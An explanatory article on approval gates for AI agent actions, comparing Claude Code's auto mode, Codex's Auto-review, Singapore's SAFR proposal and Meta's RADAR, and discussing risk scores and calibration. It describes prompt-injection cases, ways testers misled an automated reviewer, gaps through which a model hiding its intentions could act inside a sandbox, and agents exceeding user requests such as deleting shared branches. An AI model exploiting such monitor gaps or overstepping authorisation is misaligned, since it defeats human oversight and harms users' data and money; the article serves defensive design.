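# Risk-scored human approval of AI agent actions: thresholds, decision records and audit logs

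## What an approval gate does

An approval gate checks an AI agent's proposed action before it runs. The gate can let the action run, stop it, or hold it until a person approves or rejects it. Many gates first give the action a risk score, a number for how likely or how bad its harm would be, and then store a record of the decision. Developers put gates around actions that are hard to reverse, such as paying a supplier, deleting data or emailing a customer.

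### Agents and tool calls

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an AI agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code, calling other software or sending messages. A tool is any function in outside software that the agent can trigger. The agent's language model only produces text. The host program, the software that runs the agent, gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, called a tool call, containing the tool's name and input values. The host program carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which uses it in its next step.

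The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, lets a model find and call tools without a person choosing them. The standard recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call.

A tool call is only text until the host program acts on it, and an approval gate operates before that happens. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats this moment as the basic unit of agent security. In the paper's account, the model's choice of a tool is only a proposal, and a separate part of the system has to decide whether anybody authorised the action.

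An agent's actions need a different check from a chatbot's text. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the reader can ignore it or ask again, but a wrong tool call takes effect without anyone reading it first. Yang (2026) points out in *AgentTrust* that generating new text does not restore a deleted file or undo a password leak. Filters for harmful language are also of limited use. Yang gives the example of a command that erases a whole disk. A content filter judges the command by the words around it, although what matters is that nobody can undo it. An instruction to pay a supplier contains no harmful language, and whether it does harm depends on who owns the account.

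Few tool calls appear to be irreversible. In a sample of 998,481 calls to its models, Anthropic put the share at 0.8%. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. These figures are estimates, since Claude classified the calls and saw each one without the rest of its task. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so the share of irreversible actions could be far higher for an agent that handles money. Even so, if a gate held every call, reviewers would spend nearly all of their time on harmless ones, so designers sort the calls first.

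### A supplier payment at the gate

A company might use an agent to pay supplier invoices. The agent reads invoices from a mailbox, matches them to purchase orders and calls a payment tool. It then proposes a $10,000 payment to a supplier that the company has paid many times, but whose bank details have just changed. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster posing as the supplier may have sent the new details. Money sent to a fraudster is hard to recover. Payments by agents are still at an early stage, but financial authorities are preparing for them. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, plans a trial environment for agents in payment services and corporate treasury work, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*.

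The agent proposes a payment by producing a tool call with the payee, the account number and the amount, and the gate intercepts the call before it reaches the bank. The gate needs more than the call itself to judge it. In Yang's design, each action arrives with its type, the tool's name, a description, the input values, the raw command and the time. For the payment, the date the account number changed would also be useful. The gate must be on the only route to the bank, because an agent that can reach the payment tool another way can bypass the check.

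A set of rules, a statistical model or another language model then estimates the payment's risk and gives it a score. The supplier is familiar and the amount is ordinary, but the account is new, so this payment should get a higher risk score than the same payment to the old account.

The gate then chooses a disposition, meaning how to handle the proposed action, by comparing the score with one or more thresholds at which the handling changes. Fixed rules usually apply as well. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an arrangement in which rules first deny some actions, other rules then allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. They classify actions by reversibility and by how much damage a mistake would do. Surapani and colleagues likewise hold that a score should not replace absolute prohibitions, and should only determine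 how much scrutiny an otherwise permitted action receives. No rule forbids the $10,000 payment, but its score is above the threshold for asking a person, so the gate escalates it.

Escalation means holding the action until a human reviewer approves or rejects it. In one method, described in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system saves a snapshot of the complete call, including its inputs and risk assessment, and sends the reviewer a request. The agent can work on other tasks in the meantime. If the reviewer approves, the system restores the snapshot and continues from where it stopped. Without the snapshot, a clerk could approve one payment and the agent could make a different one, for instance because it had read another email while waiting. If the reviewer rejects the action, the agent receives the rejection and the reason for it.

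In the example, an accounts clerk sees the supplier's name, the amount, and the old and new account numbers. The clerk could call the supplier on a number that was on file before the change, and approve the payment only if the supplier confirms the new account. If the clerk approves the payment, the payment tool runs with exactly the values the clerk approved. If the clerk rejects the payment, the tool does not send it.

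In either case the gate stores a decision record of what the agent proposed, how the scorer rated it, who or what decided, and what the system executed. These records form the audit log, which is append-only, meaning that software can add entries but is not supposed to alter old ones. In a careful design, the gate logs the decision before the system executes the action, so that a crash halfway through does not leave a payment without a record.

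### The four dispositions

A gate can rule on an action in four ways:

- **Run**: the action executes at once.
- **Run and flag**: the action executes at once, and the gate marks it for later attention.
- **Escalate**: the action waits for a human decision.
- **Deny**: the action does not execute, and no reviewer sees it first.

Not every design has all four, and the names vary. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) uses three. *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper that MAS published with financial and technology companies in July 2026, has four, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann's summary, *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. The framework is only a proposal, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory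 expectation.

| Disposition | Yang | SAFR, per Rajah & Tann | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | allow | auto-execute | execute |
| Run and flag | warn | observe (nearest match) | none |
| Escalate | review | escalate | ask |
| Deny | block | deny | refuse |

Yang's "review" may send an action to a second set of rules instead of a person. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) describe a system that can allow, hold or block a call. A "hold" prompts the agent to reconsider, and no human takes part by default, though they suggest asking the user as an option for interactive products. A reader who compares products by the words "hold" or "review" can mistake an automatic second look for human approval.

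Chen and colleagues give the main argument for a ruling between running and denying. A guard that only separates safe from unsafe can put an edit to a scratch file in the same class as a command that wipes a home directory, and the user has to deal with both. In their scheme, "ask" is for acceptable actions whose purpose or target is unclear, and "refuse" is for actions that nothing the user intends could justify. The changed bank details belong under "ask", because the clerk can settle the matter by checking one fact. A payment that company policy forbids outright belongs under "refuse". Run and flag suits neither case, because the money would be gone before anyone read the flag.

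The gate also needs a default decision for when it fails. If the scorer crashes or a language model it relies on does not respond, a badly designed gate lets the action run. Yang's system instead returns "review" with a low confidence value, and 13 automated tests check that it does. However, a scorer outage can then fill the reviewers' queue.

### False negatives and false positives

A check's false negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. For a scorer with a threshold, holding an action for review counts as stopping it.

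The two rates have different denominators, which matters when harm is rare. In an invented example, a company's agent proposes 10,000 honest payments and 10 fraudulent ones in a month. A scorer with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10% sends 500 honest payments and 9 fraudulent ones to the reviewers. Fewer than one in fifty payments in their queue is fraudulent, although both error rates seem low. The reviewers also make errors. If they reject 6 of the 9 frauds, 4 of the original 10 get through the gate, one missed by the scorer and three approved by the reviewers.

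A guard can err by asking about a step that it should simply have run or by running a step that it should have asked about, and it is easy to reduce one error at the expense of the other. Chen and colleagues measured how often each error occurs. The language model DeepSeek-V3, acting as the guard, asked needlessly about only 3.7% of the steps that were safe to run, but it ran more than 57% of the steps that it should have asked about. Reporting only the first figure would have made it look like an excellent guard. Both rates compare the guard's decisions with labels for the right ruling, not with whether harm followed, so they are not quite false positive and false negative rates. Two language models assigned the labels, and the researchers settled the models' disagreements and audited the test set.

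### Permissions, later review and the agent's own questions

An approval gate examines a particular call, whereas permissions fix what an agent may ever do. The invoice agent's permission to pay suppliers covers both the old account and the new one. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in a mailbox. One message contains text requesting a payment, and the agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was only to read. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. Every identity check succeeds, although nobody authorised a payment. A gate can catch this by examining the call, but only if it also has the user's original request.

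A gate that judges each call separately can also miss an attack spread over many calls. In an example from Du and colleagues, a malicious log entry leads an agent to restart a service over and over. The agent is allowed to restart the service, and no single restart looks dangerous, but together the restarts keep the service offline. Du and colleagues' system therefore counts actions over the whole task.

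Review after the fact is a separate safeguard, and it comes too late to stop an action. A company that checks its agent's payments every week may find a fraudulent one days after the money has left. Later review may be enough for actions the company can undo, such as a change to a draft document, and it causes far less delay than pausing before each action.

The agent may also stop and ask on its own. Anthropic examined 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, its programming agent, and found that 11% of the agent's stops were requests for approval or confirmation before an action, while 35% offered the user a choice between approaches. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. These questions are useful but cannot replace a gate, because they depend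 on the same model whose judgement is in doubt. If a forged email leads the invoice agent to treat the new account as genuine, the agent has no reason to ask. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat model training as a first filter that reduces the number of bad proposals, and leave the decision to a control outside the model.

### Origins

The method is older than AI agents. Card issuers have long scored purchases for signs of fraud while the shopper waits, and they decline or query the suspicious ones. In 2004 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed that computer systems should weigh acceptable risk when deciding who may access what. Later researchers, including Cheng and colleagues in 2007, worked mainly on estimating the risk of a single access. Du and colleagues, who trace this history, report that few organisations adopted risk-based access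 control. They suggest that simpler methods, such as permissions tied to a person's job, may have served human users well enough, since people mostly act in good faith, work slowly and have reason to fear an audit. Agents work at machine speed and the prospect of punishment does not deter them, so Du and colleagues expect risk-based access control to suit agents better than it suited people.

A company can install every part of a gate and still lose the $10,000. The score may have little to do with how often such payments are fraudulent. The clerk may approve everything from habit, or because the screen shows too little information to judge the payments. The record may look the same whether the clerk phoned the supplier or only pressed a button. Anyone who relies on a gate therefore needs to know whether its scores reflect the actual risk, whether its reviewers catch bad actions, and what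 can be proved from its records.

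## How current platforms build the gate

Several prominent approval gates work without a numeric risk score. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, applies fixed rules and then a language-model classifier that outputs only yes or no. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, scored actions from 0 to 100 in an early experimental version, but its documentation now describes only an approve-or-deny verdict. Singapore's SAFR framework compares each action with an institution's own rules. Meta does use a risk score to help decide which code changes can skip human review.

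| Design | How it rules on an action | Numeric score |
|---|---|---|
| SAFR | Checks the action against the institution's rules | None described |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Fixed rules for safe actions, a yes/no classifier for the rest | None |
| Codex, first experimental version | A second agent scores the action from 0 to 100 | Yes, with approval below 80 |
| Codex's Auto-review | A second agent approves or denies the action | None documented |
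| Meta's RADAR | Estimates the risk of a code change | Yes |

The two programming agents work mainly on files and code, so their designs carry over to payments only in part.

### SAFR

The SAFR white paper of 3 July 2026 is an industry proposal, not regulatory guidance. It comes from BuildFin.ai, an MAS initiative for AI in the financial sector, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). Baker McKenzie adds that it does not indicate MAS's future direction. A bank that builds its gate to the SAFR design therefore cannot assume that the gate meets a regulatory requirement.

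The framework's four components share a structured record called the governance envelope, which states what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. Rajah & Tann describes the components:

1. Agent identity ties the proposed action to a registered agent, and checks that agent against the register before any other evaluation begins.
2. The controls repository holds the institution's rules, which can come from company policy, regulation, product terms or a customer's instructions.
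3. The disposition engine compares the action with the relevant rules and chooses one of the four dispositions. By Fintech News Singapore's description, SAFR's "observe" is the same as run and flag.
4. The audit log keeps a tamper-evident record of every decision.

For the $10,000 payment, the envelope would name the supplier, the new account and the amount. It would give the unpaid invoice as the reason and cite the invoice and the email with the new bank details as evidence. If the email is forged, the envelope is wrong even though every field matches what the agent read. The identity check still passes because the agent is the registered one. The payment stops only if the controls repository contains a suitable rule, such as one that escalates the first payment to a changed account. SAFR leaves writing that rule to the institution.

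Rajah & Tann's summary mentions no numeric score, but an institution could still write a rule that uses one, such as escalating any payment that its fraud model scores above a set level. The firm reports that SAFR is already applied in payments and treasury operations, where agents execute routine transactions within set mandates. It also reports that other agents review documents in wealth management or draft material for clients. The summary describes efficiency gains from these cases but gives no error rates, so they are weak evidence that the gate stops bad payments.

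### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In its original default mode it asks the user before it does either. Auto mode hands most of these decisions to software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions:

- The first tier runs at once. It contains tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions that the user has chosen always to allow.
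- The second tier also runs without a check by the classifier. It contains edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect later through version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files.
- The third tier goes to the classifier. It contains everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

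The tiers are a rough sorting by risk with no number attached. A payment tool would belong to the third.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a language model with instructions to lean towards blocking gives a one-word answer, yes to block the action or no to let it run. If it answers yes, the model examines the same material again, reasoning step by step before deciding. The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through a few harmful actions that the first stage had stopped. The design has no threshold to adjust, so Anthropic controls how strict each stage is through the wording of that stage's final instruction.

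The classifier's instructions have a fixed part and three parts that users can edit. The fixed part explains how to work out what an action really does. The classifier must treat a chain of joined commands as one action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier must judge the script's contents. The editable parts list the systems the user trusts, the actions to block and the exceptions to allow. By default, there are more than twenty blocking rules, including rules against irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside, turning off logging and skipping review on shared systems.

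The classifier checks the blocking rules first, then the exceptions, and then whether the user authorised the action. It interprets authorisation narrowly. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of development in a code project), and the agent tried to delete a batch of them from the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

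The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls from the session. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, such as the text of files and web pages, because attackers can plant instructions there (prompt injection). In Anthropic's tests, putting the explanations and results back made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted, though the test set held only 52 such actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

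The restriction prevents the classifier from checking where the agent got a value. If the user never mentioned a job number, the classifier cannot distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented. A payment gate built this way would have the same problem with the supplier's new account number. It would receive the user's request to pay the invoices and a tool call containing the number, but nothing showing that the number came from an unverified email.

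Later versions give the classifier more facts about an action's context. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions a check on whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, and another on the state of a project before a command that could discard unsaved work. The same approach would suit payments. The host program could look up when a supplier's account number last changed and give the classifier that date without showing it the supplier's emails.

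A separate probe scans what the agent reads. When a file or web page seems to contain planted instructions, the probe adds a warning before the content reaches the agent. An attacker then has to get past the probe and lead the agent to propose an action that the classifier allows. The classifier also checks the hand-over when one agent gives work to another, because the second agent would otherwise treat the first agent's instructions as the user's own. The unauthorised payment in Surapani and colleagues' example depends on this mistake. When the second agent returns its results, the classifier reviews everything that agent did, but by then it can only add a warning.

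When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually keeps working. It receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. Auto mode mostly runs or denies actions itself, and goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent is running in the background with no user to ask, the program stops at that point.

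Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. It initially stayed optional for large companies and for customers who reach Claude through cloud providers, to give administrators time to review the change. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. The company defends the change partly by citing a study in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than paid human testers did. The classifier still misses some harmful actions in Anthropic's own tests, and the company recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that run a live service. A payment to a changed account is similarly hard to undo.

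### Codex's Auto-review

Codex starts from a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by default the agent has no network access and the sandbox typically confines it to the current workspace. Actions within these limits run immediately, and the agent must request approval for anything beyond them. Auto-review changes only the reviewer, replacing the user with a second agent.

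OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the requests that go to this reviewer, including commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders, visits to new websites and calls to outside tools whose settings require approval. Calls to a payment tool would reach the reviewer only if somebody had set the tool to require approval.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain why a second agent makes the decision. Developers optimise the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. In their snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. The main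 agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The snapshot is good evidence that Auto-review saves people time, but it does not show how many of the 713 approvals were correct.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the main agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls with their results, and the exact action, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though OpenAI notes that it rarely does. Anthropic's classifier works from much less information. In the payment example, a reviewer like Codex's could read the email with the new bank details and notice that nobody had confirmed them, but it would also read anything the fraudster had written to persuade it. The prompt in the first version told the reviewer to treat the transcript as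 untrusted evidence and not as instructions, but a language model may not always follow such a warning. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

No published test has settled which choice is better. In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, prompt injections succeeded against Codex with Auto-review but never against current Claude models in auto mode. However, the Claude models also resisted almost all of the attacks without a gate, so the difference may have little to do with how the two gates work.

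Auto-review's developers also acknowledge that it examines an action only when the agent asks to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox or write a request that looks harmless, and they do not offer Auto-review as protection against such a model. Auto-review nevertheless became easier to use in August 2026, when Codex gained a command-line option, approve-for-me, that passes approval decisions to the reviewer without any change to the settings file (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*).

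### The score that Codex started with

The first version of the reviewer did use a numeric score. *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, a March 2026 change to Codex's code, introduced the reviewer under the name "guardian". The guardian had to return a risk level of low, medium or high, a score from 0 to 100, a written rationale and a list of evidence. The program approved the action if the score was below 80 and denied it otherwise. A comment in the code equates scores below 80 with low and medium risk, but the decision used only the score. The description of the change gives no reason for choosing 80 and does not relate the scores to how often harm occurs.

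By April 2026, the documented output did not include the score. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) lists four fields for each review: a status, a risk level from low to critical, an assessment of the user's authorisation, and a rationale. OpenAI's page on Auto-review doesn't mention a score or numeric cut-off either. OpenAI probably dropped the score, but neither source confirms this, and the software could still calculate one internally.

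The newer fields separate an action's risk from the user's authorisation, which a single score combines. According to OpenAI's guidance on running Codex safely, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, as well as high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised. Deleting a database is equally destructive whether or not the user asked for it, so a score for damage alone cannot distinguish the two cases. For the supplier payment, the reviewer likewise has to decide whether the user's request to pay invoices covers an account the user has never seen.

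### Meta's RADAR

Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) system uses a risk score to sort proposed code changes, or diffs, a growing share of which come from AI agents. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that lines of code per developer more than doubled in a year, while the share of changes that received a timely review fell. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and accepted more than 331,000, or about 62%.

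The accepted changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate of human-reviewed code, which suggests that the score can pick out a large group of safe changes. It does not show that RADAR reviews code better than people do. If its score is any good, RADAR accepts the safest changes and leaves the riskier ones to human reviewers, whose incident rate would then be higher even if they did their job well. A company can often reverse a bad code change once it notices the problem, which makes errors less harmful than they would be for payments.

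### Enforcement outside the model

An agent must not be able to act without passing through the gate, and an instruction in its prompt, such as "ask before paying", does not ensure this. In Codex, the operating system blocks a forbidden connection whatever the model writes. In Claude Code, the host program sends the tool call to the classifier before running it. The classifier is also a language model and can make mistakes, but the agent cannot choose whether it runs.

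Users can undo this protection by granting broad permissions. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent write any Python program and run it without review. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had such a rule. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026, and many of these rules were just as broad. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it is on. OpenAI advises users to write narrow rules instead.

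An invoice agent that is allowed to run Python could make payments without separate permission if the bank credentials are on the same machine. The company can prevent this by keeping the credentials in a payment service behind the gate, where the agent cannot read them.

The reviewer also needs protection. In *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, the guardian ran in a read-only sandbox and could not request wider permissions. It also did not inherit the user's rules about which commands to allow, because those rules could have influenced the review or silently approved commands.

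### Binding an approval to an action

An approval should cover one exact action. The platform can ensure this by executing a saved snapshot of the approved call, or by comparing the new call with the approved one field by field and refusing it if the payee, account number or amount has changed. The approval should also expire after one use, or the agent could send the same $10,000 payment twice.

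When Codex's reviewer denies an action, the user can pick it from a list of recent denials and approve it for one retry. OpenAI specifies that the approval applies only to that exact action, not to similar ones later. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can still refuse if the policy does not let users override that type of denial.

The reviewer also has to see the whole action. The first version of Codex's guardian shortened long strings in the proposed action to about 1,000 tokens and marked each cut. A payment instruction would fit easily within that limit, but the harmful part of a long command could be cut, and the guardian could then approve the command without seeing that part.

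Permission given in conversation is much harder to tie to a specific action. Anthropic found that in most of the harmful actions its classifier had let through, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case the user had asked the agent to clean up a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the history of the shared code. In others, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic tried to correct the error by rewording the instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

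In an accounts department, the equivalent mistake would be to treat the clerk's approval of last month's payment as consent to pay the new account. An approval with fixed fields avoids this problem because the software compares account numbers instead of interpreting a sentence.

### Timeouts and repeated denials

Codex's first guardian had 90 seconds to respond. If it timed out, crashed or returned unreadable output, the program assigned the action a risk score of 100 and denied it. This kept unreviewed actions from running, but a score of 100 could mean either that the action was extremely dangerous or that the review had failed, and only the written rationale showed which.

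OpenAI now reports timeouts separately from denials, and Codex notifies the main agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. After a denial, the agent should look for a safer method or ask the user, but after a timeout it may be reasonable to submit the same request again.

Human reviewers take longer than 90 seconds and may be away for days. The gate therefore has to keep pending requests in permanent storage so that a restart does not lose them, and it needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. For a payment, the safe rule is to let the request expire without sending the money. If silence counted as approval, a fraudster could get an invoice paid by submitting it before a long weekend. Expiry also prevents reviewers from approving an outdated request, such as one for an invoice that has since been paid another way.

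Limits on repeated denials stop an agent from trying variations until one succeeds. Codex's auto-review ends the current turn, the stretch of work that follows a user's message, after 3 denials in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews. Auto mode also has a limit of 3 consecutive blocks, but its other limit is 20 blocks in the whole session. If a reviewer denies every tenth request, any 50 reviews contain only 5 denials, so the agent never reaches auto-review's limit, but it would reach auto mode's after 200 requests. These limits offer little protection for payments, because a single fraudulent transfer is enough to lose the money.

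### Who may approve

When Claude Code or Codex needs approval, it normally asks the user who gave it the task. This suits a programmer working on their own files. For payments, companies commonly require the approver to be someone other than the requester. An invoice gate would therefore have to verify who is answering and whether that person may approve a $10,000 payment to a new account. SAFR's identity component covers the agent, so the institution would need a separate check on the approver.

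Codex's user authorisation field records a language model's judgement about the user's authority for an action, so it cannot replace this check. It does not verify the user's identity or look up what the company allows that user to approve. Vaughan nonetheless suggests that the field can serve as evidence for SOC 2, a type of audit that examines, among other things, whether only authorised users can reach a company's systems.

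Both companies also keep some decisions out of individual users' control. Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve actions classed as hard denials, such as sending code or secrets to outside parties. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Administrators can add hard denials or turn auto mode off for the whole organisation. In Codex, a company's reviewer policy takes precedence over a user's.

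Some requests go to a person even when the automatic reviewer is on. For example, OpenAI's Codex asks the user before it operates another application on the computer. A company could divide its invoice approvals similarly, letting software approve routine payments to known accounts and having a named member of the finance team handle payments to any account that has changed.

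## What a risk score measures

The first version of Codex's reviewer scored actions from 0 to 100, but the number had no unit. An action scoring 40 was not necessarily twice as dangerous as one scoring 20. Other methods do have units, though not always the same ones. The term "risk score" covers at least four quantities:

- **A probability of harm**: the chance, between 0 and 1, that the action does damage.
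- **An expected loss**: that chance multiplied by the size of the damage, usually in money.
- **An ordinal index**: points that a designer assigns to features of the action and then adds, multiplies or averages. Ordinal points put actions in order without measuring how far apart they are.
- **The agent's confidence**: the model's estimate that its own action will succeed.

In an invented example, the $10,000 payment to the changed account could have a 0.02 probability of fraud, an expected loss of $200, an index of 12 out of 25 and an agent's confidence of 0.98. These figures are consistent. The agent can be right to expect success, because it counts the payment as successful if the bank carries it out, and the bank would also carry out a payment to a fraudster.

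*NEXUS* (2026) describes a scorer that estimates a probability using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a number between 0 and 1. The nine features describe an agent's whole plan, including its length, its total estimated cost and whether any step is irreversible. The score in *CASEL* (2026) is closer to an expected loss because it multiplies the estimated probability that a tool call fails by the estimated consequence. The paper's comparison of methods also lists REFLEX, which uses the model's confidence to decide when to call a stronger model. Confidence is better suited to that decision than to gating payments.

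### Calibration

A scorer is calibrated if its scores match how often actions prove harmful. For example, about 2% of the actions it scores 0.02 should prove harmful. To check this, a tester groups actions with similar scores and compares each group's average score with the share of its actions that proved harmful. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size, and is 0 for a perfectly calibrated scorer.

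Only one of the four quantities, the probability of harm, can be calibrated in this sense. Expected loss can be checked in a similar way, since payments with an estimated loss of $200 should lose $200 each on average, although a few large frauds can dominate that average. An ordinal index cannot be calibrated because a score of 12 points does not correspond to any frequency. A company could record how often payments with 12 points turn out to be fraudulent, but using that frequency as the score would replace the index with a probability. The agent's confidence can be calibrated against how often its actions succeed, but this does not measure harm.

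Developers can correct a badly calibrated scorer using cases with known outcomes. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities, while isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. In *NEXUS*, Platt scaling reduced the calibration error by a factor of about 6.5, but the final test used only about 64 cases, 15% of a synthetic set of 428. A benchmark's builders also decide how common unsafe cases are. If a third of the plans in a benchmark are unsafe, a scorer calibrated on it will probably overstate the risk at a company where one plan in a thousand is unsafe.

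A calibrated score can still be useless for sorting. In the earlier example of 10 frauds among 10,010 payments, a scorer that gave every payment a score of 0.001 would be almost perfectly calibrated but could not separate frauds from honest payments. Another scorer could rank every fraud above every honest payment and still get all the probabilities wrong. Good ranking is enough for a company that only wants its clerk to check the 50 riskiest payments each day, but a company that wants to weigh the likely loss against the cost of a check also needs accurate probabilities.

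A threshold can also work without calibrated scores. *CORA* (2026) uses cases with known outcomes to set a threshold that limits the average rate at which harmful actions run, as long as new cases resemble the old ones.

Calibration is hardest to check when harm is rare. If one in 10,000 payments to known accounts is fraudulent, a company that makes 10,000 such payments a year would average one fraud a year, but it could easily see none or two in any given year. One year of records is therefore not enough to tell whether a score of 0.0001 was right, double the true rate or half of it. The company may also never learn whether some of the payments it stopped were fraudulent.

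### Why multiplied points mislead

Designers who lack data often use points instead. In a common scheme they rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings. This can reverse the order of two risks, as in an invented example:

| Action | Chance of loss | Size of loss | Expected loss | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000,000 | $100 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| B | 1 in 10 | $100 | $10 | 4 × 2 = 8 |

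Action A has ten times the expected loss of action B, yet B scores higher. A gate that escalated every action scoring 6 or more would hold B and let A run.

The order reverses because the ratings compress the differences in likelihood and loss. B is 1,000 times as likely as A to cause a loss, but its likelihood rating is only 4 times as high. A's loss is 10,000 times as large as B's, but its severity rating is only 2.5 times as high. When each step on a scale stands for a multiple of the step before, the ratings behave like logarithms, and multiplying two quantities means adding their logarithms. Adding the exponents of ten for probability and loss gives −4 + 6 = 2 for A, an expected loss of $100, and −1 + 2 = 1 for B, an expected loss of $10. Adding the ratings instead of multiplying them would help only if a step stood for the same multiple on both scales.

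*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analyses the tables many organisations use to combine ratings of frequency and severity. Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than 10%. It can give very different risks the same rating, or give the smaller risk a higher one. The errors get worse when severe harms are rare and mild ones common, as with A and B. The blog Eight to Late (2009), discussing Cox's proof, explains that ranking risks at random can then be better than using the matrix. Payments may well follow this pattern if small mistakes are frequent and large frauds are rare.

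*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) acknowledges that people value risk matrices because they are simple and seem to work where data is scarce. That is a reasonable defence for a hazard whose cost nobody can estimate, but a weaker one for payments, where the gate has the exact amount and loses information by converting $10,000 into a severity of 4. Even a rough guess that 1% to 5% of such payments are fraudulent gives an expected loss of $100 to $500 per payment, which is more informative than a product of two ratings.

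Scales for judging AI agents can have similar faults. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a rubric in which an evaluator gives an agent's tool calls one of five labels, from "certain no risk" (3) to "likely severe risk" (0). "Likely mild risk" and "possible severe risk" both score 1. A gate that received only the number could not distinguish a probable loss of $5 from a possible loss of $10,000.

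*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) corrects one fault in a points formula for banks' AI agents but leaves another. The formula multiplies an agent's impact, from 1 to 10, by its autonomy, from 1 to 5, and combines the result with points for its tools. If the tool points had no limit, an agent that only searched documents but had 60 read-only tools would score 32, near the bank's most dangerous agents. Narayanan and Nagaraj cap the tool points and give them less weight, which lowers that agent's score to 9.2 out of a possible 38.

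Multiplying impact by autonomy causes a different problem. An autonomy of 1 means a person approves every action. An agent with the maximum impact of 10, an autonomy of 1 and the maximum tool points scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, below the 15.2 needed to leave the lowest tier. An agent that trades on the bank's behalf would get the lightest testing because a person approves its trades. The formula therefore relies on reviewers to catch the agent's mistakes.

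### A tool's general risk and the risk of one call

*STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calculates one score for what a tool can do and another for the risk of a particular call. A payment tool, for example, is dangerous in general, although most payments are harmless.

The tool's score depends on its permissions, its description and whether its source is trustworthy. Permission to run code, for instance, counts much more than permission to send email. This score is the same for every call to the tool.

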